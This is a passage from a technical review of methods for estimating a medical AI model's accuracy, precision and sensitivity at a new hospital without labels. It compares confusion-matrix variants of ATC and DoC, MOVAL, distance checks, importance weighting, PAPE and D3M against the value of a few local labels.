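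*Class-wise calibration* corrects confidence separately for the two groups. For this model, the class-wise version of DoC lowers the confidence of flagged scans by 12 points and raises that of the others by 3. Suppose the model flags only 80 of 1,000 scans at a new hospital, again with confidence 0.92 on every scan. Ordinary DoC leaves the accuracy estimate at 92%. The class-wise version estimates that the model is right on 64 of the 80 flagged scans and 874 of the other 920, for an overall accuracy of 93.8%.

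Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, keep the two groups apart and so obtain every cell of the matrix. If the model flags $n_+$ target scans and leaves $n_-$ unflagged, then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TP}} = n_+\,\widehat{\mathrm{Precision}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{FP}} = n_+ - \widehat{\mathrm{TP}},$$

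$$\widehat{\mathrm{TN}} = n_-\,\widehat{\mathrm{NPV}}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{FN}} = n_- - \widehat{\mathrm{TN}}.$$

Among flagged patients, TP is the number who are ill and FP is the number who are healthy. Among unflagged patients, FN is the number who are ill and TN is the number who are healthy. Sensitivity, for example, is TP / (TP + FN).

Their two methods estimate precision and NPV differently. CM-DoC takes the source precision and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target among flagged scans. It estimates NPV the same way, using the unflagged scans. CM-ATC sets two confidence thresholds on source data, one so that the share of flagged scans above it equals the source precision, and the other so that the share of unflagged scans above it equals the source NPV. It then estimates the target precision and NPV as the shares of flagged and unflagged target scans above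 those thresholds.

For comparison, they also tested CBPE, which uses the uncorrected average confidence in each group, and "naive" versions of ATC and DoC, which replace accuracy with another metric. To estimate sensitivity, for example, naive DoC takes the source sensitivity and subtracts the drop in confidence over all scans.

### Errors between three X-ray collections

Flühmann and colleagues used three public collections of chest X-rays: CheXpertPlus from Stanford (223,228 X-rays), PadChest from a hospital in Spain (160,861) and NIH ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). Each collection served in turn as the source, with the other two as targets. On each source, they trained separate models for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. This gave nine models and 18 pairs of model and target.

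The table gives the MAE on the targets, in points. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBPE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| ATC, naive | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| DoC, naive | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
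| CM-ATC | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| CM-DoC | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

CM-ATC is the best method in every column except AUC. Flühmann and colleagues conclude that confusion-matrix methods "reliably predicted clinically relevant counting metrics", which seems too generous given an average precision error of 15 points. CM-DoC has the largest errors of all five methods for sensitivity and AUC. Reporting only CM-ATC's accuracy error of 2.8 points would make the method look much more dependable than it is for the metrics a hospital needs.

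On held-out source data, CM-ATC's precision error was only 0.9 points, and the errors of CM-DoC and the two naive methods were just as small, so tests on that data would not have revealed the problem with these methods. CBPE's precision estimate was already off by 47 points on the source, so a developer would have noticed the failure before deployment. Class-wise temperature scaling made the models' probabilities much better calibrated but didn't consistently improve CBPE's estimates.

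Each error in the table is an average over all 18 combinations. Flühmann and colleagues don't give separate errors for the three collections, so a hospital can't see whether the errors were larger going from Stanford to Spain than the reverse. They also don't compare the estimates with assuming that each metric stays at its source value. They didn't measure how the collections differ, which they say makes the larger errors on the targets hard to interpret.

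#### A misleading mark on the image

Flühmann and colleagues altered the CheXpertPlus images to study one kind of shift at a time, and trained a model to detect pleural effusion. In the first experiment, they added white vertical bars at the sides of some images. In the training and validation data, the bars matched the diagnosis for 80% of the patients, meaning they were present if the patient had an effusion and absent otherwise. The researchers varied this share from 0 to 100% across test sets of 1,000 images, while keeping the proportion of patients with an effusion the same.

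As the bars became more misleading, the model's performance fell and the estimates fell too, but not far enough. When the bars matched the diagnosis more often than in the source, the estimates were too low. The ATC methods did best overall. ATC is exact in a similar artificial problem that Garg and colleagues devised. This may be because one feature in that problem always separates ill from healthy patients, which may not be true of real X-rays.

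The class-wise versions gained little in this experiment, because the bars affected flagged and unflagged scans in much the same way.

#### When only the prevalence changes

In the second experiment, they left the images unchanged and varied the *prevalence*, the share of patients with an effusion, from 5% to 95%, compared with 38% in the source. All the methods performed poorly. The ATC and DoC estimates were close to the true values at the original prevalence but became less accurate as it changed.

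The naive versions of ATC and DoC estimated sensitivity, specificity and AUC more accurately than the confusion-matrix methods did. These metrics don't depend on prevalence, but the confusion-matrix methods wrongly predicted that they would change. The confusion-matrix methods were better for accuracy and precision, which do depend on prevalence, but their errors were still high.

The model that always reports confidence 0.92 shows how this can happen. It flagged 80 of 1,000 scans at the new hospital. The middle column below is the matrix CM-DoC would estimate. The last column is the true matrix if the only change is that the disease is rarer.

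| | Source | New hospital, CM-DoC estimate | New hospital, only prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 160 | 64 | 32 |
| Healthy, flagged | 40 | 16 | 48 |
| Ill, not flagged | 40 | 46 | 8 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 760 | 874 | 912 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 58.2% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98.2% | 95% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The accuracy estimate is off by only 0.6 points, but the estimated precision is twice the true value. A hospital that relied on this precision estimate would expect one false alarm in five warnings and get three in five. Naive DoC gives the right sensitivity here, because the overall confidence hasn't changed, but it makes the same mistake about precision. Real models usually give higher scores to ill patients, so their confidences also shift when prevalence does. This may be why the estimates in the experiment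 followed part of the change.

The correction used for the wildlife cameras would recover the last column exactly, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. If precision and NPV stay fixed instead, the middle column is right, and you can't tell from the model's outputs which case applies. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining performance estimates with methods that detect a shift and identify its type. In this example, such a method would have to find the difference in the images.

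### MOVAL and its 6,572 settings

The class-wise thresholds in CM-ATC come from earlier work by the team behind MOVAL, which used them only to estimate accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* extends that work into a general tool. MOVAL gives each predicted class $j$ its own temperature, DoC correction or ATC threshold, chosen on source validation data. For ATC, the threshold $t_j$ satisfies

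$$\Pr_S\big[s(x) > t_j \,\big|\, \text{model predicts } j\big] = \Pr_S\big[\text{correct} \,\big|\, \text{model predicts } j\big].$$

To estimate another metric, such as sensitivity, MOVAL refits the parameters so that the estimate matches that metric's true value on the source. Besides maximum confidence, it can use entropy, energy and Doctor, a score based on the sum of the squared class probabilities. The recommended version, MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three combinations of score and calibration method.

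MOVAL's developers tested their own tool and chose different combinations of three methods for different tasks and metrics. A hospital with a new task would have to use one of these combinations without knowing whether it suits that task.

They report results for 6,572 test settings over six tasks, but many of these repeat the same shift with another metric, another way of training the model or less validation data. Of the 449 distinct combinations of task and shift, 421 use synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur. Only 28 involve real sites or scanners, and none of these involves chest X-rays. The next table gives the errors for these 28 in points, with their spread across targets. For skin lesions the metric is accuracy. The other tasks require a model to outline an organ or lesion on magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, and the metric is the F1-score, which measures how well the outline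 overlaps the true one.

| Task | Real targets | MOVAL Ensemble, real targets | MOVAL Ensemble, synthetic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 datasets | 3.9 ± 3.8 | not tested |
| Heart | 4 sites | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 4.3 ± 5.0 |
| Prostate | 5 datasets | 1.6 ± 1.4 | 1.7 ± 2.2 |
| Brain lesions | 12 scanners | 25.5 ± 12.3 | 2.1 ± 3.3 |

On brain lesions, the error was twelve times as large for real scanners as for synthetic shifts, so a developer who tested only on synthetic shifts would have been badly misled. The headline error for three-dimensional scans, 7.7 points, hides this failure because it averages the prostate and brain results over both kinds of shift. The ensemble also wasn't the best choice for the real scanners, since one of its class-wise ATC variants, based on energy, had a lower error of 16.8 points.

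#### The 43% reduction

The claimed 43% cut in estimation error on real-world classification matches the skin-lesion result. The source dataset had about 10,000 images in seven classes, and the seven target datasets, all from other institutions, had between 200 and 12,413 images each. Class shares vary widely across the targets, with ordinary moles making up 34% of one and 99% of another. MOVAL Ensemble's average error in estimating accuracy was 3.9 points, compared with 6.9 for temperature-scaled ATC with maximum confidence, which the developers rank as the best existing method.

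That comparison treats all existing methods as based on maximum confidence, although Garg and colleagues had already used ATC with negative entropy. In MOVAL's results, temperature-scaled ATC with an entropy score has an error of 5.5 points without class-wise calibration, and the reduction relative to this is 29%. Class-wise calibration alone reduced the error of ordinary ATC from 8.3 to 6.0 points but barely changed the error of DoC (15.3 and 15.1) or temperature scaling (11.0 and 11.1).

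The MOVAL paper doesn't list the errors for the individual skin datasets, but their spread of 3.8 points is almost as large as their average. If that spread is the standard deviation over the seven datasets, the largest error must be between about 5 and 13 points.

For other metrics, the skin results resemble those for chest X-rays. The ensemble's sensitivity estimates, averaged over the lesion classes, were off by 23.0 points, and its precision estimates by 18.7. The best existing methods had errors of 23.6 and 18.6, so the tool offered practically no improvement. When the disease is very rare or its prevalence changes, the tool's developers advise treating precision estimates only as rough indications and checking them with a modest labelled sample.

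They describe MOVAL as comparatively robust to changes in class shares. They tested this on small photographs, using target data that contained only the two classes that were rarest in training. Class-wise calibration reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which still leaves the estimate far from the true accuracy.

Class-wise calibration can also make accuracy estimates worse if developers trained the model to emphasize rare classes, as they might for a rare disease. For one such model, tested on corrupted photographs, MOVAL Ensemble's estimates were off by 12.4 points on average, compared with 4.5 for ordinary ATC. MOVAL's developers suggest sharing parameters among classes with similar frequencies in such cases, but this lowered the ensemble's error only to 11.5 points.

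### Scans unlike any in the source

Class-wise calibration still relies on the model's confidence, which can be high for an image unlike anything in its training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) proposes counting such images as errors, regardless of the model's confidence.

They represent each image by its *embedding* $f(x)$, the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. For each target image, they find the 25 training images with the closest embeddings, $n_1,\dots,n_{25}$, and take the average distance to them:

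$$D(x) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{k=1}^{25} \lVert f(x) - n_k \rVert.$$

The distance threshold is the 99th percentile of distances among the source validation images. ATC-Dist counts an image as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is below the distance threshold. Suppose 1,700 of the hospital's 2,000 scans pass the confidence test, but 240 of these are too far from the training data. ATC's accuracy estimate is 85%, and ATC-Dist's is 1,460 out of 2,000, or 73%. A variant, ATC-DistCS, sets a separate distance threshold for each predicted class.

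With the same confidence threshold, the distance check can lower ATC's estimate but never raise it, which helps when that estimate is too high. On the source data, the check lowers the estimate by at most about 1 percentage point, because only 1% of the validation images fail the check.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested 18 or more models on each dataset. Across the datasets, the median reduction in error compared with ATC was 30%. The table shows some of their MAEs, in points, with temperature scaling and a single confidence threshold for all classes. PathMNIST contains tissue images in nine classes, and its test images come from a different site.

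| Target | ATC | ATC-Dist | ATC-DistCS | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, fourth and fifth hospitals | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| PathMNIST | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| FMoW | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| iWildCam | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 |

The check helped on both sets of tissue images. For one Camelyon17 network, Roschewitz and Glocker plotted the embeddings and found a region with many target patches but few source patches, where most of the predictions were wrong. COT did even better on Camelyon17, where the balanced classes satisfy its assumption about class frequencies.

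Adding the distance check to plain agreement between two models reduced the estimation error on Camelyon17 from 5.0 to 3.6 points. Roschewitz and Glocker write that confidence-based estimates were systematically better than agreement-based ones, but agreement combined with the distance check had a smaller error than ATC-DistCS on both Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

The check made ATC worse on iWildCam. Roschewitz and Glocker attribute this to the validation set, which lacks some of the species and so gives a poor distance threshold. Rare diseases could cause the same problem. ATC-DistCS uses the common threshold for any class with fewer than 20 validation images, and at 5% prevalence it takes about 400 scans to get 20 ill patients. Even with 20, the 99th percentile of the distances is close to the largest one, so one unusual scan could set the threshold.

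The distance check would not have prevented the precision error in the prevalence example, because scans don't move further from the training data when fewer patients are ill. Roschewitz and Glocker tested it only for accuracy and not on X-rays. Using it in a confusion matrix would require some care, because it would count every distant scan that the model left unflagged as a missed case. If 5% of the 920 unflagged scans in that example were too far from the training data, the check would count 46 missed cases, although the hospital has only 40 ill patients.

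The MOVAL experiments don't show whether adding the distance check to class-wise calibration and an ensemble improves the estimates. MOVAL's developers, who include Roschewitz and Glocker, list the check among the methods they plan to add. Flühmann and colleagues also left it out of their chest X-ray comparison.

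## Patient-record models at individual hospitals

Patient records have columns such as age, weight and ward, which make it easier than with images to identify which kinds of patient are more common at a new hospital. Researchers using such data often state their assumption about the shift first and derive the accuracy estimate from it. They usually assume covariate shift, meaning that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome at every hospital. A hospital can discuss this assumption with its doctors more easily than ATC's assumption that two kinds of mistake will cancel. But the assumption may well be false, because Yu and colleagues found that concept shift, in which those chances differ, is prevalent in tabular data.

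### Reweighting the source errors

*Importance weighting* counts each source error according to how common that kind of patient is at the target:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_T=\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[\text{model wrong on } x_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Suppose the source has 1,000 labelled patients, 800 of them under 65 and 200 older. The model is wrong about 10% of the younger patients and 25% of the older ones, so its source error is 13%. At a new hospital, 70% of the patients are older. The weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the younger patients and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the older ones, and the estimated error is

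$$0.8\times0.375\times0.10+0.2\times3.5\times0.25=0.205.$$

The estimated accuracy is therefore 79.5%, compared with 87% on the source. The estimate is noisier because it now depends mostly on 200 patients. Its standard error is 2.2 points, about twice that of the source figure. If only 20 of the 1,000 source patients were older, each of them would have a weight of 35, and the standard error would be almost 7 points.

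If the source had no older patients, computing their weight would require dividing by zero. A program that rescales the remaining weights to average 1 would report the younger patients' error rate, 10%. The true error could be anything from 3% to 73%, depending on the model's error rate on the older 70% of patients. A distance check like the one in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* could flag the older patients, but it couldn't provide their error rate.

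Real records have too many columns for anyone to count every combination. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell target records from source records. If it gives a record the probability $h(x)$ of coming from the target, the weight is

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

With equal numbers of source and target records, a source patient with $h = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4.

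### When only tested patients have labels

Source labels may be incomplete too. A hospital knows whether a patient had a high blood level of some substance only if a doctor ordered the test. This *selective labels* problem distorts the accuracy measured at the source hospital, even before the model is used at another one.

Suppose doctors at the source test 10% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones. This gives labels for 80 younger and 100 older patients, and the model is wrong on 8 of the younger and 25 of the older. Its error is 18.3% among tested patients but 13% among all source patients. Weighting each tested patient by $1/\pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the chance of being tested, corrects this, because each tested younger patient represents ten patients and each older one represents two. The combined weight $w(x)/\pi(x)$ also corrects for the new hospital's age mix. It is 3.75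 for younger patients and 7 for older ones, and the estimated error is again 20.5%.

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, published in June 2026, Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a model $\hat\mu(x)$ that predicts the loss $L$ for each kind of patient. The loss can be any measure of how wrong a prediction is. Written with the weights above, their estimator is

$$\hat\psi=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\hat\mu(x_j)+\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{\substack{i\in S\\ \text{tested}}}\frac{\hat w(x_i)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\big(L_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big).$$

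The first term averages the predicted loss over all patients at the target. The second adds a weighted correction based on how far the predicted loss was off for tested source patients.

Suppose the loss model predicts an error of 20% for older patients, but the true error is 25%. The first term is then 17%, 3.5 points too low. With the correct weights, the second term adds the missing 3.5 points. If the weights for older patients are 10% too small, it adds only 3.15 points, and the estimate is off by 0.35 points. Weighting alone, with the same weights, would be off by 1.75 points. The remaining error is the product of the two mistakes, so it is zero if either the loss model or the weights are correct. Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust*.

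It is robust only to mistakes in these fitted models, and it still requires covariate shift, some overlap between the two hospitals' patients, and no hidden reasons for testing. The last condition means that tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of a high result. This seems doubtful, because doctors order tests when they suspect something.

### Hospital 208's model at three other hospitals

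Ulichney and Coston used eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained models at hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database average in age and ethnicity, and estimated the models' loss at hospitals 443, 199 and 283.

The models predict four results: high BNP (a sign of strain on the heart), high troponin-I (damage to the heart muscle), high creatine kinase (muscle damage) and low blood oxygen. The loss is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, so these estimates can't be read as error rates. If a model gives a patient a 70% chance of high BNP and the test confirms it, the loss is 0.3.

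The paper plots the estimates and their 95% intervals without giving the values, so the table describes them in words. "Source figure" means the uncorrected loss among tested patients at hospital 208.

| Hospital | Patients, compared with hospital 208 | Doubly robust estimate compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 443, large teaching hospital in the South | Younger, more African Americans | BNP: the source figure is clearly lower. Creatine kinase and low oxygen: correcting for covariate shift alone gives a different estimate with a narrower interval. |
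| 199, large teaching hospital in the Northeast | Similar ages, more white patients | BNP and low oxygen: the source figure is clearly lower. Troponin-I: correcting for either problem alone gives much the same result. |
| 283, mid-sized non-teaching hospital in the Midwest | Older, more of unknown or "other" ethnicity | Creatine kinase: the methods roughly agree. Low oxygen: the paper lists this case once as agreement and once as disagreement. |

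Two of the three hospitals could therefore be too optimistic about BNP, and one about low oxygen, if they relied on the source figure. The estimated loss for troponin-I and creatine kinase varied less between hospitals.

"Too optimistic" here means more optimistic than the doubly robust estimate. Nobody could check any of these estimates against the true loss, because the untested patients have no results. A partial check seems possible, since the database should also contain results for tested patients at the other three hospitals. A large mismatch between the estimates and those results would show that something was wrong, but a close match wouldn't show that the estimates were accurate for untested patients. The models' features were demographics, admission details and type of intensive-care unit, which leave out much of what might prompt a doctor to order a test.

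In a second experiment, the researchers checked the method itself by keeping the real patients' features but simulating the outcomes and the decisions to test. The doubly robust estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overstated the loss, and this bias grew as testing depended more on patients' features. The doubly robust estimator's advantage was less clear in total error, which includes noise as well as bias. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at hospital 443, as did correcting only for selective labels at hospital 199. At hospital 283, the intervals were too wide to tell which estimator had the lowest error.

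This simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design. In separate tests on fully artificial data, Ulichney and Coston broke the assumptions one at a time. When a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, or when the same features led to different outcomes at the target, every estimator became more biased as the violation grew.

### PAPE

Importance weighting can also repair confidence. A change in the mix of patients can spoil a model's calibration, as with the easy and hard scans described earlier. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, propose a method called PAPE that recalibrates the confidence for the target's mix of patients. It has four steps:

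1. Train a classifier to tell target records from source records, and turn its output into weights.
2. Using these weights, fit a mapping from the model's score to the share of source patients who have the outcome.
3. Apply this mapping to the scores of the target records.
4. Average the resulting chance that each prediction is right, or use these chances to fill in a confusion matrix.

Take 100 source patients to whom a model gives an 80% risk of some disease. Of these, 80 are younger and 84% of them are ill, while 20 are older and 64% of them are ill, so 80% are ill overall. With the weights 0.375 and 3.5 from before, the younger patients count as 30 and the older ones as 70, which gives a risk of

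$$0.3\times0.84+0.7\times0.64=0.70.$$

PAPE therefore treats a score of 0.8 as a 70% risk at the new hospital. The model's own scores and predictions don't change.

Białek and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, the accuracy estimate is off by at most the calibration error that remains on the target. A related bound in their appendix adds the average error in the weights to the calibration error. If the true weights average 1 and the estimated weights are off by 0.1 on average, this bound grows by 10 percentage points.

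#### What the census test covers

Białek and colleagues tested the estimators on US census data from all 50 states, not on hospital records. The models predict the answers to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is employed or has public health insurance. The researchers trained five kinds of model on each state's 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data, and estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 data in chunks of 2,000 records. After exclusions, they had 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,557 chunks. They tested each model only in the state it was trained on, so the experiments cover a shift of one or two years but not a move to a new place.

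The table gives the average error in units of the metric's standard error, which is how much the metric varies between random samples of 2,000 source records. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and CBPE is PAPE with every weight set to 1.

| Estimate | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source value, unchanged | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| DoC, fitted | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
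| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error on 2,000 records is about 0.9 points. PAPE would miss by 0.87 points on average, DoC by 1.0 and ATC by 1.4. Someone who knew the model's exact long-run accuracy would still miss by about 0.8 standard errors, or 0.7 points, because accuracy on a sample this size varies by chance. So PAPE is close to the best one could expect on this data, but DoC is not far behind at estimating accuracy. PAPE's lead was larger on chunks where performance had changed a lot.

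The comparison is a little unfair to DoC because Białek and colleagues fitted it on random samples of source data, as Moreo did in his test on reviews. ATC and DoC were also not designed to estimate AUC or F1.

Three of PAPE's four authors work at NannyML, a venture-backed company that develops software for monitoring deployed models. *We Don't Need No Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and Perrakis, 2024), an earlier version of the PAPE paper, reports that NannyML released CBPE in its own software library in 2022. The three therefore have a commercial interest in the result, and independent tests on hospital data would be more useful than another comparison on census data.

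(The appendix formulas for F1 and AUC contain misprints. One divides the number of correctly flagged patients by the number of flagged patients before putting it into a formula for F1 that needs the count itself. It is safer to fill in the confusion matrix and calculate the metrics from that.)

#### Fewer target records

Most hospitals testing a new model will have fewer than 2,000 recent records. For a model with 80% accuracy, chance alone makes measured accuracy differ from long-run accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points with 2,000 records, 1.4 with 500 and 2.3 with 200. The gap between PAPE's estimate and measured accuracy should grow at least this fast as the number of records falls.

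A small target set also gives the classifier less data for learning the weights, and no simple formula gives the size of the resulting error. PAPE, as described, applies the classifier to the same source records it was trained on. A flexible classifier could partly memorise which dataset each record came from, and its weights would then reflect the sample more than the hospital. Ulichney and Coston avoid this by fitting their auxiliary models on one part of the data and applying them to another. Białek and colleagues say that PAPE works best with few columns, because it needs more data as the number of columns grows.

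### An alarm based on disagreement

A hospital may only want to know whether its model has become worse. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) for this. It checks whether other models that also fit the source data disagree with the deployed model unusually often on new patients.

Training many complete models would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer of one network. For each patient, this layer produces a probability distribution over the raw scores instead of fixed scores. Before deployment, the developers do the following:

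1. Draw a random batch of held-out source patients and record the model's usual prediction for each.
2. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for the same batch by sampling raw scores, turning them into probabilities, and picking a class at random with those probabilities.
3. Record the disagreement rate of the set that differs most from the usual predictions.
4. Repeat this with many batches to see how high the maximum normally gets.

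D3M repeats steps 1 to 3 on a batch of the same size, made up of unlabelled patients from the new hospital. With a 10% significance level, it raises an alarm if the result is at or above the 90th percentile of the source values. Suppose the batches contain 50 patients and that percentile is 12 disagreements. If the most different set of predictions disagrees on 15 patients at the new hospital, D3M raises an alarm.

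Picking a class at random makes the disagreement depend directly on confidence. If the model gives its top class a probability of 80%, a random pick differs from it 20% of the time. D3M should therefore respond to falls in confidence much as AC does, and it may miss patients for whom the model is confident but wrong.

#### Detection and false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a small heart-disease dataset in which each hospital is a separate domain, and on the Camelyon17 tumour slides. Performance was worse on the new data in both cases, so every alarm was correct. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, with the standard deviation over ten runs for D3M. Detectron, an earlier method, also uses disagreement but needs the training data and further training at the new site.

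| Batch size | Heart disease, D3M | Heart disease, Detectron | Camelyon17, D3M | Camelyon17, Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 24% | 89% ± 20 | 97% |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 57% | 93% ± 5 | 100% |
| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 82% | 99% ± 2 | 96% |

D3M's false alarm rate on source data was below 10% in these runs. D3M worked very well on the tumour slides, where the change in appearance is large. On the heart records, the detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 patients, and it varied so much between runs that a hospital couldn't know whether its own run was a good one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this variation as a shortcoming.

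A test that checks only whether source and target records differ detected 98% of the heart-disease cases with 50 patients. It looks better than D3M on these cases because they include no harmless shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using the GEMINI dataset of Canadian internal-medicine patients. They ran two tests, neither of which moved the model to a new hospital. In the first, they trained the model on older records and applied it to later half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms at a 5% significance level. According to the project's web page, methods that measure the distance between datasets raised many. In the second, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then applied it to data with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell, and D3M raised alarms more often as the share grew.

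### An alarm or a number

Suppose half of all new hospitals would see a real drop in performance, and that D3M's false alarm rate at the others is 10%. If D3M detects drops at the rate it achieved for heart disease with 50 patients, an alarm raises the probability of a drop from 50% to 87%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 26%. With 20 patients, the absence of an alarm is almost uninformative, lowering the probability only to 45%.

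An alarm also doesn't show whether the model is good enough. If a hospital needs 80% accuracy, a fall from 92% to 85% should trigger an alarm, even though the model still meets the requirement. A model with 75% accuracy at both the source and the hospital would raise no alarm but would be unsuitable. A hospital can compare a numerical estimate with its own requirement, and PAPE can provide that estimate for precision or sensitivity as well as accuracy.

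The estimate is more useful only if it is roughly right, and concept shift can make it wrong without any detectable change in the features. If the model in the age example were wrong for 35% of the older patients at the new hospital, the true error would be 27.5%, but importance weighting would still give 20.5%. D3M wouldn't reliably detect such a change either.

D3M requires the hospital to have only the model and the stored disagreement rates. Importance weighting and PAPE require combining both hospitals' records, or at least sharing enough to compute the weights, which privacy rules may prevent. But developers must build D3M's special last layer into the model, so a hospital can't add D3M to an ordinary finished product.

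D3M seems better suited to monitoring a model already in use than to approving a new one. When the evidence is weak, it raises no alarm, which could be mistaken for approval, while the suitability filter withholds approval. In the heart-disease test with 20 patients, D3M raised no alarm in three out of four cases where the model had become worse.

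## What a small number of local labels adds

The hospital could also have a radiologist diagnose some of its 2,000 scans, then count how often the model is right. Label-free methods exist to avoid this work, so one way to judge them is by how many labels would be needed to estimate the model's accuracy as closely.

### How many labels match a label-free estimate

Suppose the hospital picks $n$ scans at random and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The share of the $n$ predictions that are right varies around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. With $a = 0.8$ this gives

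$$0.80\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{n}} \approx \frac{0.32}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \left(\frac{0.32}{E}\right)^2$$

labels match a label-free error of size $E$. ATC's error of about 12 points, both at the fifth pathology hospital and on the pooled cameras, is no better than 7 labels. The error of about 5 points that the better methods achieved on the cameras is worth 41 labels, and ALine-D's 1.3 points on the satellite images about 600.

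These counts depend on the model's accuracy. Matching an average error of 5 points takes 61 labels if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 12 if it is right 95% of the time. The normal approximation is rough for very small samples. With 7 labels, the exact average error is 12.6 points, and there is a 21% chance that the model gets all seven right and appears perfect.

When the average error is 5 points, the error at a single site can still be much larger. With 41 labels, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 points on either side, so a hospital that requires 75% accuracy couldn't be sure that a model scoring 80% on those labels meets the requirement. But the hospital can calculate this interval from its own labels, while a benchmark MAE doesn't provide one for a new site. The calculation also holds under covariate, label and concept shift, because it doesn't use source data.

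A hospital that only wants the accuracy on these 2,000 scans needs somewhat fewer labels, about 460, to match the 1.3 points. Each scan it labels leaves one fewer on which the model's accuracy has to be estimated.

### Which labels count

The formula assumes that the hospital chooses the scans to label at random. If only patients whom doctors sent for further tests have labels, the selective-labels bias returns, and collecting more such labels doesn't remove it. The cases must also be independent, and neighbouring patches from one tumour slide are not.

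Wrong labels cause a bias too. If the radiologist is wrong about 10% of scans in a two-class task, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the measured accuracy will be

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1 = 0.74.$$

If the radiologist and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the measured accuracy may be too high instead.

Disease rarity is the most serious limit on what a few local labels can add. In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 80 of them. Estimating its sensitivity with an average error of 5 percentage points takes about 41 ill patients, and finding that many means labeling about 820 randomly chosen scans. A random sample of 41 scans would contain two ill patients on average and has a 12% chance of containing none.

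Precision takes far fewer labels to measure, because the hospital knows which 270 scans the model flagged. Labelling just over 50 of these gives the precision to within 5 points. The 20 missed cases are harder to find because they are among the 1,730 unflagged scans. If the hospital labels 200 of those, it should find two or three ill patients. It will estimate the sensitivity at 100% if it finds none, which has about a 10% chance, and at 65% if it finds five.

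### Models that report no confidence

Some products return only a verdict, such as "effusion present", so a hospital can't calculate AC, DoC or ATC for them. It can still check the verdicts against local labels. *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation using models that take an X-ray and a written question, then return an answer in words. The two main models were MedGemma 4B, a general medical model, and CheXagent 8B, which is specialized for chest X-rays. The questions covered six findings, and the X-rays came from a US academic hospital's intensive-care population (MIMIC-CXR), a US outpatient population (OpenI) and the Spanish hospital behind PadChest.

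The error rates differed greatly between institutions. CheXagent's false positive rate for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) was 55.6 percentage points higher at MIMIC-CXR than at OpenI, and its rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) was 26.2 points higher. For MedGemma, the differences were 26.1 points for atelectasis and 7.5 for edema, but the atelectasis figure is very uncertain because one of the two rates comes from only 18 images without atelectasis.

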